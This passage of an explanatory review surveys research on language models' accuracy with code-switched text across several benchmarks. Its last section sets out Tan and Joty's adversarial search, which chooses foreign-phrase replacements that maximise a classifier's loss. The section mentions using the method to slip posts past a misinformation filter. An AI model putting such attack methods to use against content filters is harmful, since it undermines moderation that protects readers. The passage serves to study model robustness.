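| Llama 3B | 0.37 (+8) | 0.35 (+3) | 0.43 (+2) | 0.42 (+5) |
| Qwen 3B | 0.40 (+8) | 0.49 (+3) | 0.50 (+3) | 0.48 (0) |
| Allam 7B | 0.51 (+1) | 0.39 (+4) | 0.49 (+3) | 0.44 (+7) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.35 (+13) | 0.50 (+4) | 0.52 (+3) | 0.46 (+7) |
| Qwen 7B | 0.47 (+5) | 0.51 (+2) | 0.56 (+1) | 0.56 (−1) |
| Llama 8B | 0.38 (+6) | 0.50 (0) | 0.50 (+2) | 0.49 (+4) |
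| Llama 70B | 0.61 (+5) | 0.67 (0) | 0.68 (0) | 0.64 (+2) |
| Qwen 72B | 0.63 (+3) | 0.68 (0) | 0.68 (0) | 0.66 (0) |

The score rose in 24 of the 32 combinations, stayed the same in seven and fell by one point in the other. Mistral's score rose from 0.35 to 0.48 in Arabic, its weakest language. Allam, which is strong in Arabic, gained only one point. Qwen 72B did not improve in German, French or Chinese.

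This asymmetry is the study's best evidence that familiarity matters. The linguistic distance between English and Arabic is the same in both directions, and both versions of the test mix the two languages. English nouns raised the Arabic scores of all eight models, but they should have lowered them if distance or mixing itself caused most of the harm. The two directions differ in whether the new words are easier or harder for the model than the words they replace. The gains also tend to increase with the gap between the model's score in English and its score in the other language (r = 0.78 across the 32 combinations).

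The tests were originally in English, so an English noun in an Arabic question is often the original word, and it may replace a clumsy translation. This could matter a lot, since Semenov and Sennrich raised Llama 2's Indonesian score by 24 points just by translating the questions better. Some of Mistral's gain in Arabic may come from better questions rather than from the model's knowledge of English.

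Testing Allam on the German questions with Arabic nouns inserted could separate these explanations. Allam scores 12 points higher in Arabic than in German, so if familiarity explains the effect, the Arabic nouns should raise its score, even though the questions were originally written in neither language. Mohamed and colleagues used English in every mixture, so their results can't show whether any familiar language would help or only English.

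The largest models also show an asymmetry that familiarity with the two languages can't explain. Qwen 72B does about equally well in English and French, yet inserting French nouns into English questions lowers its score by 4 points, while inserting English nouns into French questions doesn't lower it. One possible reason is that French text with English words is common online and English text full of French nouns is rare, so the model's training data may contain more of the first mixture. The inserted English nouns also restore the questions' original wording, which could have hidden a small loss.

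### Several languages at once

Mohamed and colleagues also used MMLU to test whether more languages in the same question do more harm. They drew the foreign nouns from Arabic and Chinese, from French and German, or from all four.

| Model | Clean English | Arabic and Chinese | French and German | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Qwen 3B | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
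| Allam 7B | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Llama 8B | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Llama 70B | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

The average drop was 6.3 points with all four languages, 5.8 with Arabic and Chinese, and 5.5 with French and German, so going from two foreign languages to four made little difference. This makes sense if each foreign noun lowers the score independently, because the number of replaced nouns stays about the same.

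Non-Latin scripts weren't a particular problem either. Allam, Llama 3B and Llama 70B all did better with Arabic and Chinese nouns than with French and German ones. Familiarity is an obvious explanation for Allam, but it doesn't fit Llama 70B, which scored higher on tests entirely in French or German than on tests entirely in Arabic or Chinese.

### A warning and some extra training

The simplest remedy is to tell the model that the prompt mixes languages. Mohamed and colleagues preceded each question with an instruction that described the model as an expert in code-switched text, named the two languages and asked for the best answer.

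The result depended almost entirely on the model family. All three Qwen models improved with every inserted language, and Qwen 72B rose from about 0.65 to 0.70–0.72. Allam improved by at most a point, and Mistral lost a point or two. The Llama models did much worse. Llama 70B fell from 0.67 to 0.50 with Chinese nouns, and Llama 3B fell to 0.31–0.34, close to guessing.

The warning seems unlikely to have made Llama understand less of the text. A fall to near chance looks more like a problem with the form of the answer. For example, the instruction may have clashed with the way the test reads the model's choice. Qwen's improvement is also suspicious, because Qwen 72B ended up above its clean-English score of 0.69. A warning about foreign words could at best undo the harm they cause, so the rest of the gain presumably came from a general effect of the instruction, such as a clearer request for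 an answer letter. Mohamed and colleagues didn't try the instruction on the clean questions, so there is no way to tell how much of Qwen's gain is related to mixed languages.

The other remedy was fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The team fine-tuned Llama 8B on about 14,600 examples based on transcripts of TED talks. In each example, the model received an English sentence and its translation and had to write a version that mixed the two. None of the examples involved answering mixed-language questions, but the model's accuracy on such questions rose by 4 points with Arabic nouns and 3 with French ones. The Arabic gain recovered a little over a third of the 11 points the model had lost with Arabic.

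These gains are more believable than the effect of the warning, but they may not come from practice with mixing. Every example also contained a full translation, so the model may just have learned more Arabic, German, French and Chinese. Fine-tuning another copy on the same sentences without mixing would show whether the mixed text matters. In a later version of the study, published in July 2026, Mohamed and colleagues call the gains "modest but reliable" and report the same asymmetry between inserting English words into other languages and inserting foreign words into English.

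### Two sentences in different languages

Not every study finds a drop. *Evaluating Multilingual and Code-Switched Alignment in LLMs via Synthetic Natural Language Inference* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and colleagues, 2025) reported that mixing languages did no harm and could even help. In its task, which resembles XNLI, the model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "Some of the violinists are not tired" contradicts "All of the violinists are tired."

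The team generated such pairs from templates and used a program to translate them from English into Arabic, German, French, Hindi and Swahili. In the mixed version, the premise was in one language and the hypothesis in another, so no sentence mixed languages. They tested six models on 1,000 pairs for each combination of languages.

The most striking gain was Gemma 7B's, from 17.0% with both sentences in English to 32.9% with an English premise and a Hindi hypothesis. But there are three possible answers, each correct equally often, so guessing would score 33.3%. Gemma went from far below chance to roughly chance, which is hardly evidence of better reasoning. A score of 17% suggests the model often gave an answer the scoring program didn't accept, or consistently picked the wrong label.

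The other models follow the same pattern. The table compares each model's score when both sentences are in English with its scores on the ten combinations of English and another language. It leaves out Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 7B, whose mixed scores are all within about five points of chance.

| Model | Both sentences in English | English with another language |
|---|---|---|
| Fanar 9B | 65 | 43.2 to 60.6 |
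| Phi-4 | 43 | 32.6 to 42.2 |
| Mistral 7B | about 29 | 31.0 to 42.2 |
| Gemma 7B | 17 | 24.8 to 42.6 |

Fanar and Phi-4, which score above chance in English, did worse on all ten mixed combinations, so the models that could do the task show the usual drop. Mistral and Gemma, which score below chance in English, did better on all ten. Fanar's scores also fit the familiarity explanation fairly well, since it averaged 60% when English was mixed with French and 46% when it was mixed with Hindi or Swahili. Translation errors could account for some of that difference, because mistranslating "all", "some" or "not" can change the right answer.

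The team no longer claims that mixing languages generally improves reasoning. Their revised version, *Evaluating Trustworthy Multilingual Alignment in LLMs via Synthetic Natural Language Inference*, published in September 2026, notes that several models score near chance and lists translation errors and problems with reading the models' answers among the possible causes of the gains. The revision describes a more lenient way of reading those answers, but its accuracies for the mixed pairs are identical to the earlier ones.

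### Korean words in questions about Korea

*Can Code-Switched Texts Activate a Knowledge Switch in LLMs?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that foreign words can help. It uses 2,372 multiple-choice questions about Korea, on subjects such as history, law and traditions, from Korean exams, textbooks and websites. GPT-3.5 translated them into English and generated candidate mixed versions, with English grammar and the important nouns in Korean. Two bilingual annotators then chose and corrected the mixed questions.

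The table shows scores from two comparisons, in per cent. The models listed relevant facts before answering in the English comparison but answered directly in the Korean one, which is why the mixed scores differ slightly.

| Model | English → mixed | Mixed → Korean |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5 → 78.6 | 78.2 → 80.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.4 → 80.1 | 78.7 → 80.9 |
| Solar | 58.9 → 65.0 | 66.0 → 66.4 |
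| Llama 3 70B | 62.8 → 64.1 | 61.7 → 63.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 57.8 → 59.0 | 59.6 → 60.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 53.3 → 57.0 | 57.8 → 58.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.5 → 53.9 | 54.3 → 49.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.6 → 53.0 | 51.6 → 52.3 |

Korean nouns raised every model's score, though some gains were tiny. When the models answered directly, all eight except Gemma 2 27B still did better on mixed questions than on English ones. The effect also varied by subject. Solar, a model from the Korean company Upstage, rose from 38% to 63% on history, while GPT-3.5 fell from 49% to 38% on general knowledge.

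Seven of the eight models did better still when the whole question was in Korean, although all or nearly all of the eight had seen much more English. For questions about Korea, Korean was effectively their stronger language, and the mixed questions gave them part of that advantage. Mohamed and colleagues found much the same thing in reverse, since Mistral's score on Arabic questions with English nouns lies between its Arabic and English scores. The familiarity explanation can still hold, but a model's familiarity with a language seems to depend on the subject, so the language's share of the training data alone is not a good enough measure of it.

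Kim and colleagues concluded in an early version of the study that models that are better at Korean gain more from the mixture. The published scores loosely support this. The three models with the best Korean scores gained between 4 and 7 points, while only one of the other five gained more than 1.4.

Kim and colleagues think that the Korean words help a model retrieve information about Korea. In one example, the question asks which activity does not belong to 정월대보름, a holiday celebrating the first full moon of the lunar year. Given the Korean name, Solar described the right holiday and answered correctly. The English version gave only the description "the first full moon of the lunar year", and Solar confused the holiday with Dano, a different one.

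That example could also be a translation problem, because the English question leaves out the name. Other translations are wrong. One option in a weather question says in Korean that convective rainfall is frequent, but the English version reads "Heavy rainfall often occurs in Daeryuseong", which treats the Korean word for "convective" as a place name. The mixed version avoids this mistake by keeping the Korean term. GPT-4o answered "None of the above" to 99 of the English questions but only 8 of the mixed ones, although every question had a correct option. Kim and colleagues attribute most of these 99 answers to a failure to follow instructions, but badly translated options would also make that answer more likely.

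The gain from Korean nouns has the same weakness as the gain from English nouns in Arabic questions, because in both cases the inserted words come from the test's original language. The Korean gains may also reflect memorisation. Kim and colleagues warn that the models' training data may include the original Korean questions, because the exams and texts are freely available online. If so, a few Korean nouns might be enough to trigger a memorised answer. New questions, written separately in English and Korean by people who know the subject, would avoid both problems.

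## Sixteen language pairs and conversations written by people

The inserted languages in those experiments, Arabic, German, French, Chinese and Korean, all have plenty of text online, so the results can't show how well models handle a language that is rare in their training data. CodeMixQA, the benchmark by Winata and colleagues, covers a wider range of languages, including Toba Batak, which is spoken in northern Sumatra and has very little digital text.

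### One question, four mixtures

The 1,000 questions in CodeMixQA come from SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions that even strong models often get wrong. One question is which kibbutz the singer Simon Le Bon lived on in 1978. GPT-5.2 rewrote each question twelve times, each time mixing English with a different language: Toba Batak, Bengali, Spanish, French, Hindi, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Marathi, Urdu or Chinese. Many people type Bengali, Hindi, Marathi and Urdu in Latin letters when they mix them with English, so GPT-5.2 also produced romanised versions of those four, bringing the total to sixteen variants.

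Within each variant, GPT-5.2 mixed the languages in four ways: switching words at random, switching wherever a switch seemed natural, keeping English grammar throughout, and keeping the other language's grammar throughout. The results can look very different. For example, one question asks for the name of the newspaper that published a television serial called *The Queen's Messenger*. The version with English grammar is the whole English question plus the Korean ending 인가요 ("is it?"). The version with Korean grammar is a Korean sentence that contains the English word "newspaper" and the English title.

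The eleven models therefore answered 4,000 mixed questions in each variant. The only baseline is the original English. There is no version wholly in Spanish or Batak, so the drops in performance include the effect of any weakness in the other language.

### Toba Batak and Spanish

The table gives scores averaged over the four ways of mixing. It leaves out the four models that scored 8.6 or less in English.

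| Model | Clean English | With Spanish | With Toba Batak | Relative drop, Spanish | Relative drop, Toba Batak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 40.1 | 37.9 | 33.6 | 5% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 28.3 | 23.5 | 20.1 | 17% | 29% |
| Qwen3 30B | 23.7 | 21.1 | 18.9 | 11% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 22.3 | 20.7 | 13.7 | 7% | 39% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.5 | 17.6 | 12.7 | 10% | 35% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 13.0 | 11.6 | 12.9 | 11% | 1% |
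| Gemma 3 12B | 8.9 | 7.6 | 11.1 | 14% | a gain of 25% |

As expected, the five models with the highest English scores lost much more of their scores with less familiar languages. Llama lost about a tenth of its score with Spanish and over a third with Batak.

The Gemma models don't fit this pattern. Gemma 3 12B scored higher on all four kinds of Batak mixture (10.2 to 12.0) than in English (8.9), so the gain is probably not luck. But it is only about 20 more right answers per 1,000 questions, and the model may have guessed more often when the question looked strange. This is hard to check because the published scores don't separate wrong answers from refusals.

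### How regular is the gradient?

The next table covers all twelve languages in their usual scripts. The relative drop compares the five strongest models' average score on the mixed questions with their average in English. The last column shows the average accuracy rating, out of 5, that speakers of each language gave for how well the mixed questions kept the meaning of the originals.

| Language mixed with English | Relative drop | Accuracy rating |
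|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 9.8% | 4.97 |
| Italian | 9.9% | 3.64 |
| Indonesian | 9.9% | 4.91 |
| French | 10.4% | 4.88 |
| Chinese | 12.0% | 4.98 |
| Hindi | 12.2% | 4.89 |
| Marathi | 13.5% | 3.58 |
| Japanese | 13.6% | 3.95 |
| Korean | 13.8% | 4.97 |
| Bengali | 15.3% | 4.95 |
| Urdu | 17.9% | 3.36 |
| Toba Batak | 26.1% | 2.65 |

The largest and smallest losses are in the languages one would expect, but the languages in between don't follow the expected order. Marathi has far less text online than Japanese or Korean, yet its losses are about the same. Indonesian losses are the same as Spanish and slightly smaller than French. Losses are between 10% and 15% for every language except Urdu and Batak, and differences of about a point within that range mean little.

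The writing system may explain part of the order of the languages. The four with the smallest drops all use Latin letters, so GPT-5.2 could leave most names unchanged. In other scripts it sometimes respelled them. For example, it wrote the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim's name in katakana in a Japanese version of one question, and Stella Obasanjo's name in Bengali letters in a Bengali version of another. The questions are about obscure facts that a model probably learned from English text, if at all, so a respelled name may be harder to connect with the fact than any ordinary foreign word. The writing system can't explain the Batak result, because the Batak text here also uses Latin letters.

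### Bad Batak

The last column of the table supports the earlier worry that some of the Batak questions no longer make sense. Speakers rated a sample of 100 questions for each variant and way of mixing. On the team's scale, 3 means that the main idea comes across with minor errors, and 2 means that important facts, names or numbers are wrong or missing. The Batak questions averaged 2.65, which seriously weakens the Batak result.

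In one published example, a supposedly Batak question reads "What is the latitude ni Lilongwe dalam format decimal?", but *dalam* ("in") is Indonesian. Another version uses *garis lintang*, the Indonesian for "latitude". GPT-5.2 evidently used Indonesian where it didn't know the Batak. The tested models handle Indonesian well, so these questions would be easier than ones in real Batak. The poor text could therefore hide the effect of unfamiliarity as well as exaggerate it.

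The ratings also have problems. Batak had a single annotator, whose average scores for accuracy and naturalness are almost identical for every way of mixing (2.71 and 2.70 in one case), so the annotator may not have judged the two separately. Most other languages also had one annotator each, so differences between languages may partly reflect how strict each annotator was. The Italian questions were rated 3.64 for accuracy and the Bengali ones 4.95, but the models' performance fell less on the Italian questions.

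Comparing ratings by the same people avoids that difficulty. In Italian, the questions with English grammar averaged 3.03 for accuracy and those with Italian grammar 4.36, yet the five strongest models scored slightly higher on the lower-rated set, 25.0 against 24.2. So models can handle a fair amount of what annotators mark as inaccurate, at least when plenty of English remains. This may not hold for text as poor as the Batak, so it seems safest to assume that bad text caused some of the drop.

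The obvious check is to score models only on questions that speakers have approved. Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues (2026) built such a set for Romanian mixed with English, German, French or Italian in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences*. Only 391 of their 715 generated sentences passed human review. Some of their generation methods were crude, including one that replaces half of the words at random. Still, a rejection rate of nearly half for major European languages is reason for caution about unreviewed text in Toba Batak.

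### The same language in other letters

The romanised variants are better evidence that familiarity matters, because their text is often good. The table gives each model's score with the usual script and then with Latin letters.

| Model | Bengali | Marathi | Hindi | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 17.7 → 11.8 | 19.2 → 11.7 | 17.8 → 14.6 | 13.9 → 15.2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 23.6 → 19.3 | 23.1 → 18.4 | 23.4 → 21.6 | 21.1 → 21.2 |
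| Qwen3 30B | 21.2 → 19.5 | 21.2 → 19.0 | 21.2 → 21.2 | 21.6 → 20.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.8 → 17.4 | 16.7 → 17.6 | 17.8 → 18.6 | 17.3 → 17.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 35.3 → 35.7 | 35.7 → 35.1 | 37.4 → 37.4 | 36.0 → 36.7 |

Winata and colleagues see no clear overall pattern, which is true of the average. But GPT-OSS 20B scored 47% below its English result on romanised Bengali and did just as badly on romanised Marathi, both larger drops than on Batak. The larger GPT-OSS model has the same weakness to a lesser degree, whereas Llama did better with Latin letters in all four languages.

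The annotator rated the romanised Bengali questions 4.92 for accuracy, so bad text can't explain the GPT-OSS models' larger losses in Bengali. Llama and GPT-4.1 each lost only 11% on the same questions. The most likely explanation is that the GPT-OSS models saw little romanised Bengali in training. If so, familiarity depends on the written form as well as the language, and Bengali's share of the web is a poor guide to how well a model reads Bengali in Latin letters. Spelling is also less predictable in romanised Bengali. Annotators noticed that GPT-5.2 wrote "surgeon" as *sarjon* and "apple" as *apel*.

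### What people find natural and what models find easy

Averaged over all variants, annotators rated questions with English grammar the least natural of the four ways of mixing, at 2.99, and those with the other language's grammar the most natural, at 3.88. The models scored higher on the questions with English grammar, at 14.9 compared with 14.4 for those with the other language's grammar. Winata and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between naturalness and performance.

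The trade-off comes mostly from two models, GPT-OSS 20B and GPT-OSS 120B. On Japanese, the 20B model scored 26.0 with English grammar and 13.0 with Japanese grammar, and the 120B model showed a similar gap. Without these two models, the difference between the averages shrinks from half a point to less than a tenth. Llama did better on the versions people preferred.

English grammar might also help because it often leaves more of the question in English, as in the Korean example about the newspaper. One "mixed" Chinese version is the original English question, unchanged. At the other extreme, three of the four Spanish versions of a question about the Billboard chart are the same sentence, entirely in Spanish except for the names. The annotator gave that sentence full marks for naturalness, even though it is barely mixed.

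The Spanish annotators' comments suggest that the amount of mixing matters less to people than whether one language supplies the sentence structure throughout. They disliked "In which año did", which puts a Spanish noun into English word order in a question that then continues in Spanish. They were happy with an English question whose only Spanish word was *posición*. This is close to Myers-Scotton's account of the matrix language, and it means that a test full of random switches is harder to read than most of what bilingual people would write.

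### Thinking in English

Some of the models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Winata and colleagues found that these reasoning traces were consistently in English, even when most of the question wasn't. A model that restates a question in English is doing roughly what Wu and colleagues asked for when they told their models to translate first. Mixing languages would then cause errors mainly by making the model misread the question, before it starts looking for the answer. GPT-OSS 120B checked Qwen3 30B's traces for faults and found more in the mixed versions than in the English ones, most often unsupported claims.

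Models do not always reason in English. Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, collected 7,000 reasoning traces from 15 models using single-language prompts and found plenty of spontaneous language mixing. Prompts in Arabic, Hindi and Thai often led to reasoning mostly in Chinese, though the three languages have little in common with Chinese or one another. The models and questions differ from those in CodeMixQA, and an English phrase in a mixed-language question may also make a model more likely to reason in English.

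Two of the studies measure dense switching in different places, one in the question and the other in the model's own reasoning. Winata and colleagues report that models did better on questions with denser switching. In a larger collection of over 80,000 traces, Lin and Jurgens found that dense switching in the reasoning was associated with wrong answers, and mostly English reasoning with right ones. These results could be consistent, because densely mixed questions in CodeMixQA often contain more English, which could explain why models did better on them. Traces show only what a model writes, and Park and colleagues look at the processing behind it.

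### Do stronger models lose less?

In CodeMixQA, the relationship between model size and robustness varied by model family. Averaged over all variants, the larger GPT-OSS model had a smaller relative drop than the smaller one, but the larger Gemma and Qwen3 models had bigger relative drops than their smaller counterparts. A floor effect probably explains the Qwen3 result.

GPT-4.1 has the best score and one of the smaller relative drops. It answers far more Batak questions correctly than Llama does, but mixing languages lowered its Batak score by 6.5 points, nearly as much as the 6.8 points Llama lost.

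Those models all predate 2026. In *Indi-RomCoM*, Das, Parmar and colleagues (2026) tested some models from 2026 on English mixed with romanised Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati and Tamil. Their seven tasks have 100 items each and include maths problems, sentiment analysis and the detection of toxic text. Each item has three versions, labelled 25%, 50% and 75% by how heavily the languages are mixed. The table shows some of the average scores.

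| Model | Clean English | Lightest mixing | Heaviest mixing | Drop at heaviest (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.7 | 63.4 | 61.2 | 7.5 |
| Sarvam-30B (trained for Indian languages) | 64.2 | 59.8 | 56.1 | 8.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 61.4 | 56.2 | 54.1 | 7.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54.6 | 51.5 | 50.5 | 4.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.3 | 46.1 | 44.3 | 8.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.1 | 48.6 | 47.9 | 2.2 |
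| Mistral-3B | 37.2 | 24.8 | 19.7 | 17.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.3 | 11.5 | 11.6 | 12.8 |

Very small models perform very badly on mixed-language prompts. Among larger models, strength in English does little to prevent a drop in scores. Claude Opus 4.6 lost about as many points as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, and more than three times as many as Llama 3.1 8B.

The comparison with Llama may be unfair, because the prompts told the models to reply in the same mixture as the question. Despite this instruction, Llama 3.1 8B replied mainly in English 99.7% of the time, while Claude did so only 36% of the time. Claude therefore more often had to write in the mixed language as well as read it, which is harder and could account for some of its extra loss.

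The table of scores in *Indi-RomCoM* almost certainly contains a copying error, because its rows for Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-9B are identical to the last digit. Two Qwen3 models and the Tamil version of Llama did better on mixed text than on English, though their English scores were low.

Hindi was the easiest of the four languages and Gujarati the hardest, which Das and colleagues attribute to how much of each the models saw in training. The amount of English left in the text doesn't explain the gap, since it was similar in Hindi and Gujarati and lower in both than in Bengali or Tamil. Poor text quality might explain some of the results, especially in Tamil. A published Tamil example contains the word *jharibharghghaghghudhiya*, which seems to be the Tamil for "verifiable". A speaker would type that as something like *saripaarkkakkoodiya*. One Tamil letter can stand for several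 sounds, and the romanisation program apparently chose the wrong ones, producing a spelling that models wouldn't have learned from text typed by Tamil speakers.

The three strengths of mixing also differ less than their labels suggest. The average Code-Mixing Index rises only from 0.25 in the lightest version to 0.36 in the heaviest. The lightest version already accounted for 5.3 of the 7.5 points Claude lost, so something common to all three versions caused most of the drop. It could be the first few foreign words, the romanised spelling or errors in translation.

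Models have made some progress on Romanian satire, where they must decide whether a mixed-language sentence is satirical or factual. Smădu and colleagues found that older open models scored between 37% and 55%, mostly little better than a coin toss. Gemma 4 31B reached 68.1% without special training, close to GPT-5 mini's 69.5%. These scores don't show how much performance drops when languages are mixed, so newer models may have become better at spotting satire, better at reading mixed text, or both.

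### Conversations between people

Using conversations written by bilingual people avoids the doubts about generated text. For *PingPong*, Farhansyah, Zhafran and colleagues (2026) recruited speakers of five language combinations and put them in groups of two to four on Discord, a chat platform. Each group had 15 minutes to talk about a set topic and could mix languages however they liked. This produced 100 conversations per combination, each 17 to 189 turns long.

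The combinations are Indonesian with English, Javanese or Sundanese with both Indonesian and English, Hausa with English, and Algerian Arabic with Standard Arabic and French. Other speakers then summarised the conversations and wrote questions about them, each with five options. The models had to answer the questions, write summaries and sort the conversations into five topics. The table gives the range of scores, in per cent, for seven general-purpose models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on the answerable questions and the topic sorting.

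| Languages | Questions | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesian, English | 4.6 to 23.4 | 45.5 to 64.7 |
| Javanese, Indonesian, English | 19.0 to 43.6 | 39.4 to 55.6 |
| Sundanese, Indonesian, English | 84.4 to 91.3 | 38.4 to 55.6 |
| Hausa, English | 29.8 to 82.8 | 30.3 to 55.6 |
| Algerian Arabic, Standard Arabic, French | 22.2 to 52.5 | 33.3 to 56.6 |

The question scores seem to contradict the familiarity explanation. Every model answered more than 84% of the Sundanese questions correctly but fewer than a quarter of the Indonesian-English ones, even though Sundanese has much less text online than Indonesian and the Sundanese conversations are the most heavily mixed of the five sets.

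That conclusion would be wrong, because the topic scores, which come from the same models and conversations, barely differ between the two sets. So the models probably understood the Indonesian-English chats about as well as the Sundanese ones, and the questions must be very different. Guessing among five options would score 20%, but six of the seven models scored below 12% on the Indonesian-English set. Scores that far below chance must have a systematic cause. The questions were supposed to require outside knowledge, so perhaps the models too often chose the last option, "No correct answer", when the conversation didn't contain the answer. Farhansyah and colleagues warn against ranking the languages, because each set has its own conversations and questions.

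Comparing models within one language is safer. On the Hausa questions, Gemma 2 9B scored 82.8% and Qwen2.5 7B scored 32.8%, a gap that might reflect how well each model handles Hausa. But extra regional training made little difference in three other languages. Sahabat-AI-Gemma, a Gemma model further trained for Indonesian languages, scored within two points of plain Gemma 2 9B on the Indonesian, Javanese and Sundanese questions.

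The human conversations also show that mixing indices alone can make artificial dialogues look realistic. GPT-4o wrote dialogues on the same topics and mixed languages about as much as people did. For two speakers, its average Code-Mixing Index was 0.54, against 0.53 for people. But its dialogues differed in other ways. In a set of 50 such conversations, people used the reply function to answer a particular earlier message about 660 times on average, and GPT-4o did so about three times. People also sent several messages in a row, returned to earlier subjects and let one person do most of the talking.

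Human-written text can therefore test whether models cope with the mixtures that people really produce, including the interruptions and tangled replies around them. But these conversations never existed in a single language, so there is no baseline for measuring how much the mixing lowers scores. A low score might come from the languages, the length, the tangled replies or a badly written question. Bilingual translators could supply the baseline by rewriting each conversation in Indonesian alone, with every reply and interruption left in place. Models could then answer the same questions about both versions, and the difference in scores would measure the effect of mixing.

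### Four languages and a chatbot

People may also mix languages differently with a machine than with friends. In Curaçao and Aruba, many people use Dutch, English, Spanish and the local creole, called Papiamentu in Curaçao and Papiamento in Aruba. In *Beyond Bilingual*, Bush, Minnaar and colleagues (2026) asked 42 students there to hold two five-minute conversations with GPT-5.5 or Llama 4 Maverick, one about university life and the other about local food and culture.

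Only 13 of the students' 479 messages contained more than one language. When students switched languages, they nearly always did so between messages. Papiamentu/o and Spanish together made up 15% of messages about university and 24% of those about culture, but the difference was statistically significant only among the students who talked to GPT-5.5.

Most of the tests so far use sentences that mix languages word by word, which would be an odd way for these students to talk to a chatbot. However, the study may underestimate how much they would mix languages on their own, because the chatbot always opened in English and had instructions to reply entirely in the language of the latest message. Only 42 of the 64 people who started the study finished it. Students who knew AI systems better switched less, which might mean they had learned to stick to English. The habit also varies from place to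 place, and it is quite ordinary for a Hindi speaker to type romanised Hindi full of English words.

Bush and colleagues' examples include a failure that a test of single questions would miss. One student wrote in Papiamentu about liking hot dogs and cheese pastries, and the chatbot asked its next question in Spanish, a similar but far better-resourced language. The student switched to English to complain, "Speak Papiamentu!" The study didn't measure whether the chatbots' answers were correct.

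## Replacements chosen to do the most harm

None of the tests described so far adjusts the mixture of languages to the model's answers. In *Code-Mixing on Sesame Street*, Tan and Joty (2021) used a program to search for the mixture that most harms a particular model's performance. To their knowledge, no one had attacked a multilingual model this way before.

The models tested are older and much smaller than today's chatbots, and they choose between labels instead of writing answers. The largest, XLM-R large, has 550 million parameters. All were trained first on unlabelled text in about 100 languages, then on English examples of the XNLI task. The task has three labels: entailment (the hypothesis follows from the premise), contradiction and neutral.

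### How the search works

A classifier gives each label a probability. Its loss is normally the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right label, so the loss is about 0.1 at a probability of 90% and 1.6 at 20%. The search looks for the mixed sentence with the highest loss:

x′ = argmax L(y, M(x_c)), over all x_c in X

Here X is the set of mixed-language versions of the original example, x_c is one of them, M is the model, y is the correct label and L is the loss. Every version in X should keep the original meaning, since otherwise y might no longer be correct.

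Tan and Joty call their stronger program Bumblebee. It works in four steps:

1. Translate the premise and hypothesis into each embedded language, or use the human translations that come with XNLI.
2. Align each translation with the English, so that every phrase has a counterpart.
3. List the foreign phrases that could replace each English one, leaving out some that would break the grammar.
4. Go through the text phrase by phrase, try each replacement on the model, and keep the version with the highest loss.

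The program needs the model's output but no access to its parameters.

In one example, the premise is "We didn't know where they were going" and the hypothesis is "We didn't know where the people were traveling to." XLM-R correctly labeled the pair as entailment. The aligner matched "the people were traveling to" with the French *les gens allaient* ("the people were going"), and the replacement gave "We didn't know where les gens allaient." The hypothesis still follows from the premise, but XLM-R now labeled the pair as neutral.

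### The average case and the worst case

The table shows accuracy on XNLI, in per cent, with up to 14 embedded languages. The random scores are averages over five runs.

| Model | Clean | Random replacements | Searched replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R large | 79.85 | 75.04 | 8.18 |
| XLM-R base | 74.06 | 65.19 | 3.53 |
| Unicoder | 73.69 | 65.55 | 3.61 |
| mBERT | 65.66 | 59.17 | 4.45 |

The clean scores are averages over 15 languages, but the mixed sentences all start from English, probably the models' best language, so comparing the two understates the harm from random replacements. XLM-R base averaged 81.32 on English and French alone, so random mixing probably lowered its score by at least 16 points, not nine.

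XLM-R large's score of 8.18 means that for about 90% of the examples the model had right, the search found at least one version that it got wrong. It doesn't mean that the model understands only 8% of mixed sentences. A model that guessed afresh among the three labels for every version would score close to zero instead of the usual 33%, because the search checks each guess against the right label and can continue until the model gets one wrong.

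The worst case matters most when someone is trying to fool the model, for instance to get a post past a misinformation filter. Tan and Joty also present it as a lower bound on how well a model would handle real mixed text, which is reasonable, but the bound is very loose. One of their sentences begins with Russian, continues with a Swahili word and ends in English, and its hypothesis starts in Chinese. Hardly anyone writes like that, so the scores with random replacements are probably a better guide to what ordinary users would see.

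### Why more languages do more harm

Suppose the program can replace ten phrases in a sentence. With one embedded language, each phrase has two possible forms, so the sentence has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions. With 14 embedded languages, it has 15¹⁰, or about 577 billion. The program tries only a tiny fraction of these because it settles on a form for one phrase before moving to the next, but at each step it has 15 forms to choose from instead of two.

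Tan and Joty found that adding languages caused more errors than searching more widely. Using only Swahili, the program turned 48.5% of right answers into wrong ones. Keeping the three best versions at each step instead of one raised this to 49.7%, whereas adding French raised it to 69.1% and adding Spanish as well raised it to 75.7%.

French replacements alone turn about 40% of XLM-R base's right answers into wrong ones. If the failures in Swahili and French were independent, using both languages would change about 1 − 0.515 × 0.603 = 69% of the right answers to wrong ones, almost exactly the measured rate. The close match is partly luck, since failures usually overlap and the program can also combine the two languages in one sentence. But adding a second language seems to work much like giving the program a second attempt.

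### When a replacement changes the meaning

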